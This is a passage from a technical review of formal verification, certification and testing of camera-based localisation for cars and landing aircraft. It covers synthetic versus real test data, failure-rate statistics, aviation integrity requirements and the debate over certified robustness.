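Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells in the last row. On the greyscale test, the backward calculation settled 3,774 cells and unrolling settled only three. The team does not yet know why unrolling, the main improvement in the earlier work, contributed so little here.

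In much of the grid, the outcome depends little on the camera. In the published model, the car slows by 2.53 m/s² without braking and by 7.93 m/s² with full braking. At 30 m/s, it needs 57 m to stop even with full braking. By this calculation, about 3,300 cells contain starting points from which no controller could avoid the obstacle. In about 3,800 others, the car would stop in time even if the controller never braked, which is more than the 2,669 cells that the earlier method proved safe. The outcome depends on the network's output only in the remaining 2,900 or so. The complete greyscale result is still an advance because it also determines whether each of these cells is safe, and nearly all of them are.

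However, the result holds only for the GAN's images, which are poor copies of the driving simulator's frames. Measured against new frames, their typical error is 0.186 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 47 of 256 grey levels, compared with 0.118, or 30 levels, for the colour world model. This comparison favours the world model because it was trained on frames of the same kind, whereas the GAN's training images are unpublished and may have looked different. Both errors are large compared with the pixel changes that verifiers can handle. For the aircraft keypoint network in an earlier section, no image passed verification with a quarter of a grey level of free noise. Akinwande and colleagues accordingly claim no formal link between their model and a camera, and all their images come from simulators.

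A more accurate perception network can also be harder to verify. In 10 GPU-hours, their method proved 120 cells safe when a small convolutional network estimated the distance to the obstacle, with an average error of 38 cm. When a much larger attention network made the estimate, with an average error of 17 cm, the method proved only 10 cells safe.

A landing would be far harder to verify than the braking test. At the same 100 divisions per variable, six pose coordinates would give a trillion cells, before adding speed and wind. Splitting cells only where necessary avoids many of these, but the undecided part still grows quickly, as the braking task with four quantities shows. None of these studies verifies an approach from the first sight of the runway to touchdown.

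## What synthetic and real test data each show

The braking and taxiing proofs cover rendered images, and how well these match what a camera records is still an open question. Certificates for single estimates have a similar gap, because each guarantee holds only under certain conditions, such as a pinhole camera, a flat scene or a limited number of wrong pixels.

In a synthetic test, a program renders an image from a chosen pose and the method has to recover that pose. The tester knows the pose without measuring it, and can render situations that are too rare or too dangerous to film. But if the renderer uses the same camera model as the proof, every image satisfies the proof's conditions. A failure can then only come from a mistake in the proof or the program. The test is still worth running because such mistakes happen, as the erratum to the homography study shows.

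Real images can break the conditions, for example through glare, worn paint or lens distortion, so only a real test can show whether they hold in use. The weak point of a real test is the reference pose, which someone has to measure or compute. If the reference is within η metres of the true position and a localiser's measured error is *m* metres, its true error can be anywhere from *m* − η to *m* + η.

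### Reference poses computed from the images

The reference poses of Cambridge Landmarks come from structure from motion, which uses only the photographs. It finds distinctive points in each image and matches them between images. It then adjusts all camera poses and 3D points together until the points project as closely as possible to where they appear in the images. The result has no scale, so the user needs at least one known distance to convert it to metres.

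Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation* that such a benchmark measures how well a localiser reproduces the output of the reference algorithm. For Cambridge Landmarks, the algorithm reconstructed the training and test images together, so both can contain the same error. If the known distance is wrong by 1%, a 100 m scene comes out 1 m too long or too short. A localiser trained on these poses learns the wrong scale, but the benchmark shows no error because the test poses have the same wrong scale. A vehicle that relies on a separately surveyed kerb would be up to 1 m off.

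Brachmann and colleagues measured how much the choice of algorithm for computing reference poses matters on two indoor datasets, 7Scenes and 12Scenes. The original poses come from an algorithm that aligns depth-camera measurements with a 3D model of the room. The team computed a second set by structure from motion. In the Chess scene, the second set reduced the average distance between projected and observed image points from 1.74 to 1.25 pixels, but the original poses aligned the measured surfaces better. Each algorithm did better on the quantity it minimises, and neither set was clearly more accurate.

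The choice of reference poses changed which localiser performed better. Brachmann and colleagues used two sets of reference poses and counted the images that each method placed within 1 cm and 1° of the reference. A modern trained method beat a feature-matching method almost ten years older under one set and lost to it under the other.

They could not repeat this for Cambridge Landmarks, which has no depth images, so their study does not give an error in centimetres for that dataset's poses. The study does suggest caution about small differences. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, the feature-matching pipeline has an error of 10.8 cm and DSAC\* has an error of 18.6 cm. Part of that gap may be due to the reference poses, which also come from feature matching. A reference error of a few centimetres would hardly matter for the smoothed version of DSAC\*, with its tolerances of 1 m and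 5 m.

Gross errors in the reference poses are more serious. *ImLoc* shows two images from another structure-from-motion dataset, Aachen Day-Night, that have nearly the same reference position although they show different parts of a building. If a test image's reference position is this wrong, a correct estimate counts as a failure. Brachmann and colleagues found the same problem in two office scenes with repetitive features, where structure from motion merged different places that looked alike. *ImLoc* recommends datasets whose reference poses also use laser scans, inertial sensors and multi-camera rigs.

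### Motion capture

For the vehicle-sign images, Ladner and colleagues tracked the camera with an external motion-capture system. Its errors are independent of the test images, so a localiser cannot learn to reproduce them. Brachmann and colleagues describe such systems as very precise but hard to install and calibrate, which limits the variety of scenes.

A motion-capture system tracks markers on the camera body, and a calibration step converts their position into the pose of the lens. With the camera that Ladner and colleagues used, a 0.5° error in this conversion would shift the sign by almost 5 pixels in the image. This would rarely change the outcome of their test, because a typical pose set covered about half of each coordinate's range. For a method that guarantees accuracy to within centimetres, the tester would need an error limit for the calibration and would have to compare it with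 the size of the pose sets.

### LARD's two kinds of landing images

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) is a public collection of landing images. Durand and colleagues used it for their runway classifier, and Theau and Ducoffe used it for their roll search. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues generated the synthetic images with Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery from any viewpoint. They chose camera poses inside a cone around the normal approach path, and a program labelled each image by projecting the known runway corners into it. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, and the synthetic test set has about 2,200 images of 79 runways.

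The dataset's real images are frames from landing videos on the web, mostly filmed from the cockpit. The first release had 103 frames from 38 runways, and later releases have about 1,800. People marked the four runway corners by hand. The videos don't include the camera's parameters or the aircraft's position, so the dataset gives the time to landing instead of distance.

LARD's real images can therefore be used to test whether a network finds the runway and its corners, but not whether a pose estimate is right or a pose set contains the true pose. A reference pose computed from the hand-marked corners could be as inaccurate as the estimates under test. Four corners give eight coordinates, which is enough in principle to solve for six pose numbers and an unknown focal length if the lens has no distortion and the frame is uncropped. But in the earlier runway example, a one-pixel error at 3,000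 m changed the distance by about 200 m.

The 2026 version, *LARD 2.0*, has about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at 260 airports, all in clear daylight. They come from three sources of satellite imagery (Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). All five tools render the same list of poses, so differences between their images come mainly from the tools.

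The work on this version also shows that a synthetic pose is exact only relative to the renderer's coordinates. Localisation needs the pose relative to the runway, whose position can differ slightly between tools. The public database of runway corners that the team started from is typically wrong by a few metres. With the dataset's 60° field of view and 1,024-pixel images, a 3 m error moves a corner by 0.4 pixels at a distance of 6,000 m, but by 9.5 pixels at 280 m.

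To correct this, the team rendered each runway threshold from directly above in every tool and discarded views with missing markings. A network trained on 500 hand-labelled views then found the corners, and a program converted their pixel positions into coordinates, giving each tool its own runway database. The paper calls these databases high-precision but does not report an independent measurement of the remaining error.

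### Training on one kind and testing on the other

Most published results on moving from synthetic to real runway images concern detection, where a network draws a box around the runway. The usual score is average precision, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the reference box by more than a threshold. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score is an average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

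*YOLO-RWY* (2024) reports that a detector trained only on LARD's synthetic images scored 76.0 on synthetic test images, 61.1 on ordinary real ones and 41.3 on a difficult real subset. Further training on real images raised the last score to 57.9. Resolution had a similarly large effect, with the score on all real images rising from 57.8 with 640-pixel inputs to 70.7 with 1,280-pixel inputs. The gap between synthetic and real scores therefore isn't determined by the renderer alone. The two test sets also differ in runways, cameras and weather. LARD reserves five runways that appear in both its synthetic training images and its real test images, which removes the difference in runways.

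*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) used private flight images from Airbus and synthetic images from X-Plane 12. It tested every detector on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight airports absent from the training data.

| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 synthetic, day | 59.0 | not reported |
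| Both of the above | 65.3 | not reported |
| 10,000 synthetic, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| The same plus 1,000 real, day | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The night results show the main benefit of synthetic data. No detector was trained on real night images, but training on synthetic ones raised the night score by 28 points. The remaining gap between day and night scores could be due to unrealistic rendering or to night images being harder. Separating these causes would require a detector trained on real night images.

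In daylight, a detector trained on synthetic images did about as well as one trained on a tenth as many real images, and training on both did better than either. *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (Lindén, Forsberg and colleagues, 2021) had similarly reported that training on synthetic images before real ones worked better than training on real images alone. Chigot and colleagues suggest that their synthetic-only detector benefited from earlier training on ordinary photographs, so its training was not purely synthetic.

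Errors in the reference labels also affect these scores. Chigot and colleagues derive their labels from GPS positions and warn that poor calibration can make the labels wrong. If a runway's box is 40 by 30 pixels and its label is shifted 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically, a perfect detection has an intersection over union of only 0.64 with the label and passes three of the ten thresholds.

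Testing a detector in a second simulator is a poor substitute for testing it on real images. In *LARD 2.0*, a detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four sources. Chigot and colleagues' X-Plane detector matched the one trained on real images. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different detectors and different X-Plane images, but a tester who had only the *LARD 2.0* result might have expected Chigot and colleagues' detector to fail on real images. The *LARD 2.0* detector trained on all five sources had the best average score, but it also had more training images than the single-source detectors, so variety may not be the only reason.

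None of these scores measures a pose. Uncertainty estimates for keypoints, which a pose calculation needs, may not transfer from synthetic to real images either. Valentin and colleagues expect their estimates to be reliable only on data to which the network generalises well, and warn that on other data the network can make large errors while reporting low uncertainty. They therefore check that the predicted corners fit the shape of the runway.

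### The pose-set tests are not a matched pair

Ladner and colleagues' pose sets took up a larger share of the pose space on the raw sign images than in the simulated landings. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of real noise, because almost everything else differed between the two tests as well.

| | Simulated landing | Recorded sign |
|---|---|---|
| Target | runway number, letter or stripes | one triangular sign |
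| Distance | 50 to 350 m | 0.5 to 1.5 m |
| Width that one pixel covers at the target | 0.2 to 1.4 m | 0.9 to 2.8 mm |
| Ranges of the three angles | 90°, 10°, 10° | 10°, 10°, 30° |
| Image size | 200 by 200 pixels | 640 by 480 pixels |

The percentages also depend on the chosen pose space. If the permitted depth range were twice as long and the method returned the same set, the percentage would halve without any gain in precision. The comparison between raw and denoised sign images is much better controlled, because the target, poses and camera are the same. It shows how much the filter reduced the sets, but lacks a noise-free version of the same images as a baseline.

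### A noise limit chosen from the test images

The limit of 3,072 wrong pixels for the sign images presumably came from the 138 test images. Ladner and colleagues write only that they determined it empirically, and they describe no other recordings.

If a tester sets the limit to the largest number of wrong pixels found in any of the 138 images, all 138 satisfy it however noisy the camera is, so the test cannot show that the limit is too low. A new image taken under the same conditions has a 1/139 (0.7%) chance of exceeding the limit, because each of the 139 images is equally likely to be the noisiest. This chance is an average over repeated experiments. For a limit found in one particular experiment, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 2.1% of future images exceed it.

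It is better to test the limit on images that were not used to set it. The tester could set the limit from 69 of the 138 images and check it on the other 69. The noisiest image is equally likely to be in either half, so there is an even chance that one of the images used for the check exceeds the limit. To get a limit that usually passes, the tester would have to add a margin, which would make the pose sets larger.

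Counting wrong pixels also requires a reference pose, because the tester has to render the ideal image and compare it with the recorded one. If the target fills a square of 200 by 200 pixels and an error in the reference pose shifts it sideways by one pixel, 400 pixels differ even without any noise, which is 13% of the limit. A limit chosen from such counts therefore includes some reference error and is higher than the camera's noise alone would require.

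### Zero failures in 100 and in 138 images

The pose sets contained the true pose in all 100 simulated cases for each target and in all 138 real ones. A method with a small failure rate could have produced the same result by luck. If it fails on a fraction p of images, independently, the chance of no failure in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

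p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 100 this gives 3.0%, and for n = 138 it gives 2.1%. Dividing 3 by n gives a good approximation. Showing by testing alone that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 images without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.001% would take about 300,000.

The 3% limit from simulation and the 2.1% limit from real images cover different risks. The simulated images satisfied the theorem's conditions, so a correct proof and program cannot fail on them. The 3% limits failures from programming mistakes without relying on the proof. On the real images, a condition could also fail, so the 2.1% limits the combined effect of broken conditions and mistakes. It does not limit how often conditions fail, because a set can still contain the true pose when they do. For example, it usually will if the set is 50 cm wide and missing edge pixels shift it by 2 cm. Counting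 wrong pixels and missing edge pixels in each image would test the conditions more directly.

Both limits also hold only if the images are drawn independently from the conditions of use. Ladner and colleagues drew the simulated poses at random from the whole pose space, but landing aircraft keep close to one path. If the method fails mostly on that path, the failure rate in use could be far above 3%. If the same 100 poses were used for all three targets, the tests also do not count as 300 independent cases.

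The real images all show one sign and come from one camera, and frames from the same recording may be almost identical. If the 138 images came from six recordings, and lighting decided whether a whole recording succeeded or failed, the test would have six independent results and the upper limit would be 39%.

Runway datasets have the same problem. Ducoffe and colleagues limited the number of images per runway partly because thousands of similar views would be far from independent. Lindén and colleagues found that airport location was the most important factor to vary. If each airport counts as one independent sample, a test with no failures in 200 images from eight airports might show only that the failure rate is below 31%. Testers who want to make claims about new airports should count airports as well as images.

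### The same target, poses and camera

To compare synthetic and real images fairly, a tester would mount a sign or a scaled runway marking in a motion-capture room, move a calibrated camera through poses typical of its intended use, and record on several days under different lighting. The tester would use images from the earlier days only to set the noise limit. For each remaining image, a program would render the same target from the measured pose, with the same resolution, focal length and lens distortion, once without noise and once with random noise at the level found on the earlier days.

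The method would then run on all three versions with the same pose space and settings. The difference in results between the clean and noisy renderings is the effect of the assumed noise. The difference between the noisy rendering and the recording comes from everything the noise model leaves out, plus reference error. The tester could estimate the share due to reference error by repeating the renderings with the pose shifted within the motion-capture system's accuracy. Comparing the width of each set in metres and degrees, image by image, would need far fewer images than comparing rare failures.

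Reference error also affects whether containment can be judged. If the motion-capture system is accurate to 2 mm and 0.2°, the true pose could be anywhere within those tolerances of the reference pose. The tester should count a success only if this whole region lies inside the returned set, count a failure only if all of it lies outside, and otherwise record the case as undecided.

Much of the software needed to pair real and synthetic landing images already exists. The *LARD 2.0* generator can render externally supplied lists of poses in its simulators and satellite tools, so a test flight with a calibrated camera could provide matching images. Ducoffe and colleagues published a video frame beside its synthetic replica as an illustration, but the weather differed and they had no measured camera pose. The test flight would need to record orientation especially accurately. At 3,000 m, an orientation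 error of 0.1° moves the runway by 1.5 pixels in an image with *LARD 2.0*'s dimensions, while a position error of 10 cm moves it by only 0.03 pixels.

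## What a certified radius says about safe navigation

Even if real images satisfy a certificate's conditions, the certificate still concerns one image at a time. To argue that a vehicle is safe, an engineer needs a limit on the error of every position estimate the vehicle uses. Getting there from a certified radius takes four steps:

- The real disturbance lies inside the perturbation set.
- The estimate for the clean image is accurate.
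- The clean error and the tolerance together are smaller than the room the vehicle has.
- All of this holds for every frame that matters.

The probability that the error in a frame exceeds *a* + ε, the limit on the clean error plus the tolerance, is at most

p(disturbance outside the set) + p(clean error above *a*) + p(certificate fails).

The last term covers failures caused by random sampling and is zero for a deterministic proof. Certification methods control only this term, since the other two depend on the world and on the localiser.

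### Disturbance, accuracy and room

A poster that turns a 20-by-20-pixel patch from black to white changes the image by 20 in L2 norm, more than 300 times the worked radius for Great Court. Attacks with physical objects are realistic. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, cite patches that make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

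A vehicle has no clean image to compare with, so it can only compute a certificate around the image it received, which an attacker may already have changed. Mangal and colleagues prove that this certificate is enough to protect a classifier if the limit on the attacker's change is known. If the certificate has radius R and the attacker changed the image by at most R, the clean image lies within the certified radius and would have had the same label. For a localiser, the clean image's estimate would have been within ε of the present one. But the vehicle cannot determine the attacker's limit from the image, and rain or a dirty lens has no such limit.

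The clean estimate may be wrong. The published errors of DSAC\* are medians, which do not bound the errors on the worse half of the images. For classifiers, Mangal and colleagues recommend reporting the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified, because no attacker within the radius can push accuracy below that share. The equivalent for a localiser is the share of images with a clean error of at most *a* and a certificate for ε. Under any attack within the radius, at least this share of estimates has an error of at most *a* + ε, apart from sampling failures.

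For classifiers, this result assumes that images with different labels are at least 2R apart. For a localiser, two poses whose images are less than 2R apart are as hard to separate as two with identical images, because an attacker can turn either image into the one halfway between them.

The tolerance then has to fit the vehicle's surroundings. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m of clearance on each side. If steering uses 0.2 m of this and the clean error another 0.2 m, the tolerance can be at most 0.4 m. The Cambridge certificates used 1 m and 5 m. A smaller tolerance can remove the certificate. Suppose the noisy estimates of one coordinate are normally distributed around the centre of the accepted region with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. With a tolerance of 1 m, 95% of them fall inside. With 0.4 m, only 58% do, which is too few for any positive radius at the required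 probability of 0.8, even with the trimmed mean of ten runs.

### Ten frames at 0.8

Suppose each frame's estimate stays within the tolerance with probability 0.8, independently of the other frames. The probability that every estimate stays within the tolerance is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, for ten frames and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a hundred.

A program using randomised smoothing can draw new noise for every frame, so it is reasonable to assume that the method's own noise is independent between frames. The 11% is then a guaranteed minimum for ten certified frames under attack, and unattacked frames will usually do better. Independence fails if the program reuses a noise pattern, or if the failures have a lasting cause such as low sun or a map error. Each frame in the following table still fails with probability 0.2.

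| Relation between the failures | All ten frames valid | At least six valid |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 97% |
| All frames fail together | 80% | 80% |
| Exactly two frames fail every time | 0% | 100% |

If all frames fail together rather than independently, the chance of a faultless sequence rises from 11% to 80%. But a system that takes the median of the ten estimates needs only six valid ones, and its risk of failure rises from 3% to 20%. Correlation therefore looks harmful for most navigation systems, because they combine frames, even though it makes faultless sequences more likely.

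Averaging over frames also reduces ordinary errors less when they are correlated. If n estimates each have standard deviation s, and any two have correlation ρ, their average has standard deviation s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With s = 1 m, averaging ten independent frames gives a standard deviation of 0.32 m. With ρ = 0.5, ten frames give 0.74 m and a thousand give 0.71 m.

### Adding other sensors

A vehicle can track its movement between camera estimates with wheel encoders and inertial sensors, a method called dead reckoning, but the errors accumulate with distance. Yi, Worrall and Nebot (2019), in *Metrics for the Evaluation of localisation Robustness*, propose two measures of robustness. The first is the share of stretches of a given length on which the vehicle receives no absolute position. The second is how wrong its initial guess can be before matching against the map fails. A long gap is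 dangerous because the dead-reckoning error can grow until the next match fails too. They tested the measures with lidar, satellite positioning and inertial sensors, but both would also suit camera-based localisation with certificates.

Suppose a vehicle ignores every frame without a certificate. If dead reckoning drifts by 2% of the distance travelled and map matching needs an initial position estimate within 1 m, the vehicle can travel through a gap of up to 50 m between certified frames. If 10% of the frames on a 1 km route are uncertified, they are harmless when scattered but not when they form a single 100 m stretch. Benchmarks should therefore report the lengths of these gaps as well as the share of certified images. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can also exploit a failed check to make a model less useful, which here would mean causing gaps on purpose.

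A worst-case limit on the camera's error also limits the error of a simple filter that combines the camera with dead reckoning. Suppose dead reckoning adds at most d of error per frame, and the filter then moves its position a tenth of the way towards the camera's estimate. If the camera's error never exceeds b, the combined error never settles above b + 9d. With b = 0.6 m and d = 1 cm, this is 0.69 m, so fusion does not improve on the camera's own limit.

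A filter that combines camera estimates with dead reckoning helps against rare errors. If dead reckoning is exact and every tenth camera estimate is 5 m off in the same direction, the combined error peaks at 0.77 m. The filter can also reject a sudden 5 m jump, because wheel odometry shows no matching movement. An error that grows by a few centimetres per frame is harder to reject, because it looks like a normal correction of drift in the dead reckoning.

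### How aviation states the requirement

Aircraft navigation has a standard way of combining these concerns. The alert limit is the largest position error safe for a given operation. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning. Because the true error is unknown in flight, the equipment computes a protection level, which the error should exceed only with a very small allotted probability. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the crew is not allowed to use the system for that operation.

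The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets integrity requirements for satellite-guided Category I approaches, in which the pilot may descend to about 60 m before having to see the runway. The integrity risk may be at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. The horizontal alert limit is 40 m, the vertical alert limit is between 10 and 35 m depending on the system, and a warning must come within 6 seconds.

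| | Category I approach | Smoothing certificate, Great Court |
|---|---|---|
| Error limit | 40 m horizontally, 10 to 35 m vertically | 5 m per coordinate |
| Permitted probability of exceeding it | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, without warning | 0.2 per coordinate and image |
| Conditions | normal operation and specified faults | pixel changes within the certified radius |
| Warning | within 6 seconds | none specified |

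The 5 m tolerance is too loose for a car in its lane but tighter than the alert limits for this approach. However, the permitted failure probability is a million times too high, and it applies to one coordinate of one image instead of a whole approach.

More computation could close this gap. If 500 noisy runs on a clean image all fall within the tolerance, one can conclude, with an error probability of 10⁻¹¹, that a single run does so with a probability of at least 0.95. If an attack lowers this probability to 0.9, the median of 45 new runs falls outside the tolerance with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Adding both error probabilities over three coordinates and 1,500 frames (150 seconds at ten frames per second) gives less than 10⁻⁷. With the Great Court noise, the certified radius would be 0.018, less than a third of the earlier value. The system would need 545 runs per frame, and any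 frame with even one bad run among the first 500 would have a smaller certified radius.

This calculation makes the certificate's own failures rare enough for aviation, but it does not reduce the probability that the disturbance lies outside the set or that the clean estimate is wrong. Showing by testing that either probability is below 10⁻⁷ would require tens of millions of independent images without a failure.

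A containment guarantee is closer to a protection level, because the returned set directly limits the position error. If the average landing set for the runway number 30 shrank equally in all directions, it would extend about 50 m from its centre in depth. This exceeds the 40 m horizontal limit, so an aircraft could not use it for this approach. The equipment would detect that the limit was exceeded, as it should with a protection level.

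### Checking the runway's shape in flight

The 2025 landing system of Valentin and colleagues computes the uncertainty of its measurements during the approach. Its network produces a heatmap for each of the four runway corners and estimates the corner's position as the score-weighted average, so the estimate can lie between pixels. The network also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate. The training loss penalises both large errors, especially when the predicted uncertainty is small, and unnecessarily large uncertainties.

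The team trained the system on 10,093 images from LARD and validated it on another 1,261, all already cropped to the runway. The mean pixel error was 0.80 with a small network and 0.50 with the best one. All versions processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

The run-time check adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method satellite receivers use to detect faulty signals. The program computes the pose that best fits the four predicted corners, uses it to project the known runway into the image, and compares the result with the predicted corners. It divides each difference by its predicted standard deviation and adds the squares. Four corners have eight coordinates and a pose has six unknowns, so two independent comparisons remain. If the predicted uncertainties are right, the sum exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2). A threshold of 27.6 gives one false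 alarm in a million images, or about one every nine hours at 30 images per second.

The false-alarm rate is very sensitive to the predicted uncertainties. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest enlarging the standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without this correction, the same threshold would produce a false alarm about every eight minutes. (The printed algorithm also has its final comparison the wrong way round and would reject the most consistent images, although the text describes the check correctly.)

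The check was tested by shifting the far end of the runway by 184 m, an error the network had made on a real example from the dataset. No pose fits corners displaced this way, and the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

With only two comparisons, however, the check misses many errors. If all four corners move together as they would under a small change of pose, the program computes the wrong pose and finds a perfect fit. Valentin and colleagues therefore warn that the check becomes less effective as the errors of the corners within an image become more correlated. In an extreme case, the network might mark the corners of a parallel runway of the same size. Those corners would fit, and the computed position could be wrong by the distance between the runways. Additional keypoints would give more comparisons, but they would also fit if they were all on the wrong runway.

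The guarantee here is statistical. Errors should follow the predicted distribution on images like those in the dataset, but the guarantee does not bound the error on an individual image under attack. A worst-case certificate gives such a bound, but only for perturbations within its specified set. The run-time check is not tied to a perturbation set and can detect an inconsistent runway prediction whether fog, a software fault or an attacker caused it.

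The check and the certificate could complement each other. An attacker who knows about the check would try to move all corners consistently, which the check cannot detect but a certificate could bound. Large faults outside the perturbation set often distort the runway's shape, which the check is good at detecting. A safety case would still have to show that few faults are both large and consistent.

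### Attacks on robot localisation

Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, attacked a different kind of localiser, one that compares the camera image with a database of images taken at known places and adopts the position of the best match. To save memory, it compresses each image's description into a short code. The attack changes pixels slightly to alter this code. Li and Shang assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the network and the compression.

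The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 256 grey levels. A match counted as correct if it was within 25 m of the true position. On a large set of street images from Pittsburgh, one version of the localiser with 32-bit codes found a correct first match for 85.2% of images before the attack and 47.1% after it. (The paper's text gives 36.9% for this case, but its results table lists that figure under 16-bit codes.) With 64-bit codes, the share fell from 87.5% to 54.8%, a smaller but still large drop.

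The images had 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels, or 150,528 values. Changing every value by 8 levels produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 12.2, about 200 times the worked radius of 0.060 for Great Court. The attack's limit on the change to any single pixel is more than 300 times the certified limit. A certificate of that size would therefore not cover an attack at the study's full strength.

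These ratios do not measure how loose the certificates are, because the two localisers are different. Li and Shang also fixed the attack's strength in advance instead of looking for the smallest harmful change, so a much weaker attack might also have worked. Measuring the looseness would require attacking the smoothed DSAC\* directly and comparing the smallest successful change with the certified radius for the same image.

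Li and Shang also ran the attack on a wheeled robot and a drone along six outdoor routes. Position errors, measured against satellite positioning, were larger under attack. They injected the perturbations through software once per second, while the camera delivered ten images per second. The test shows what an intruder with access to the image stream could do, although such an intruder might also be able to alter the position estimate directly. It does not show that a printed pattern beside the route would have the same effect. In a further experiment on eleven other localisers, they perturbed the networks' internal features instead of the images, so those perturbations have no pixel size to compare with a certified radius.

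### The dispute over norm-bounded certificates

Mangal and colleagues defend certifying robustness to small pixel changes, measured with norms such as L2 and L∞. They accept that real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound and that few control every pixel. Their main argument is that this robustness is a minimal requirement, because a model that fails on an imperceptible change is unfit for security-critical use.

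They add that nobody has a formal definition of when two images mean the same thing, so a proof needs a simpler measure of similarity. The techniques can also extend beyond pixel noise, for example by limiting a rotation angle instead of the pixel changes. A certificate covers future attacks too, so it ends the cycle in which each new defence lasts only until someone finds a better attack.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make deployed models secure and may provide "security theater". One of them, Benjamin Rubinstein, also worked on the smoothing method of Rekavandi and colleagues, so this criticism comes from within the field. The paper's central point is that a wrong answer can also be certified. For example, a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input would be certified everywhere but useless,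 much like the localiser with a constant 10 m offset.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can choose a kind of change that the certificate does not cover, and that published radii can help attackers by showing where not to search. A false sense of security might lead users to neglect other protection. The researchers acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but consider the risk of misunderstanding too great while developers present certificates as guarantees of security.

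The two papers agree on the mathematics. Both accept that a certificate guarantees that the output will not change if the attacker stays within the radius, and neither claims that it also guarantees a correct output. They disagree about how often one can know the attacker's limit and how users will interpret the word "certified".

For localisation, the minimal-requirement argument is strongest where an attacker can access the image stream, as in the robot test. Otherwise, perturbations arise naturally, and random noise almost never points in the worst direction that a smoothing certificate guards against. Resistance to that worst case is then more a sign of a well-behaved model than a condition for safe driving. Cullen and colleagues call the absence of a certificate the only reliable, actionable information that current techniques provide. That seems too strong, since incomplete methods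 also fail to certify some robust estimates, though a vehicle could sensibly treat a missing certificate as a reason to slow down.

Researchers also disagree about whether smoothing is practical during operation. Mangal and colleagues consider that it requires too much computation. They favour networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output can change, because checking such a limit takes little time. Cullen and colleagues reply that smoothing runs are easy to spread over many processors, and that networks with built-in limits are less flexible and often receive smaller radii.

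The certifier itself can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) examined a published certifier of the kind Mangal and colleagues favour, written by a team led by one of their co-authors, Klas Leino. It reports a bug that made the program compute far too small a limit on the network's rate of change. For 8,682 test images that the program had certified, the researchers found changes within the certified distance that altered the label. They reported two bugs to the developers and traced a third weakness to floating-point rounding. In response, they wrote a new certifier and proved that program correct.

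### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators do not ask for a particular certified radius. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning systems that assist pilots or work with them, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate. Developers should then verify that small input fluctuations within those conditions do not cause large changes in the output, and separately that the model handles adverse conditions, including rare and extreme cases. EASA regards formal methods as a promising way to provide some of this evidence.

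A stability certificate is well suited to small fluctuations if its perturbation set matches those of the actual camera. Durand and colleagues also describe the need for formal guarantees under foreseeable operating conditions. For adverse conditions such as glare on a wet runway, a developer would need either a perturbation set that describes glare or both test flights and a run-time check.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in the same year. It sets out principles and planned work instead of detailed robustness tests. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in operation. It also proposes starting with applications where a failure would do little harm, so a runway detector that advises a pilot fits far better than a camera system that lands the aircraft by itself.

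Valentin and colleagues state that their uncertainty estimates and run-time check meet only a fraction of the overall requirements. Before an aircraft could rely on them, developers would have to validate both across many runways, lighting conditions and approach angles, using real as well as synthetic images.
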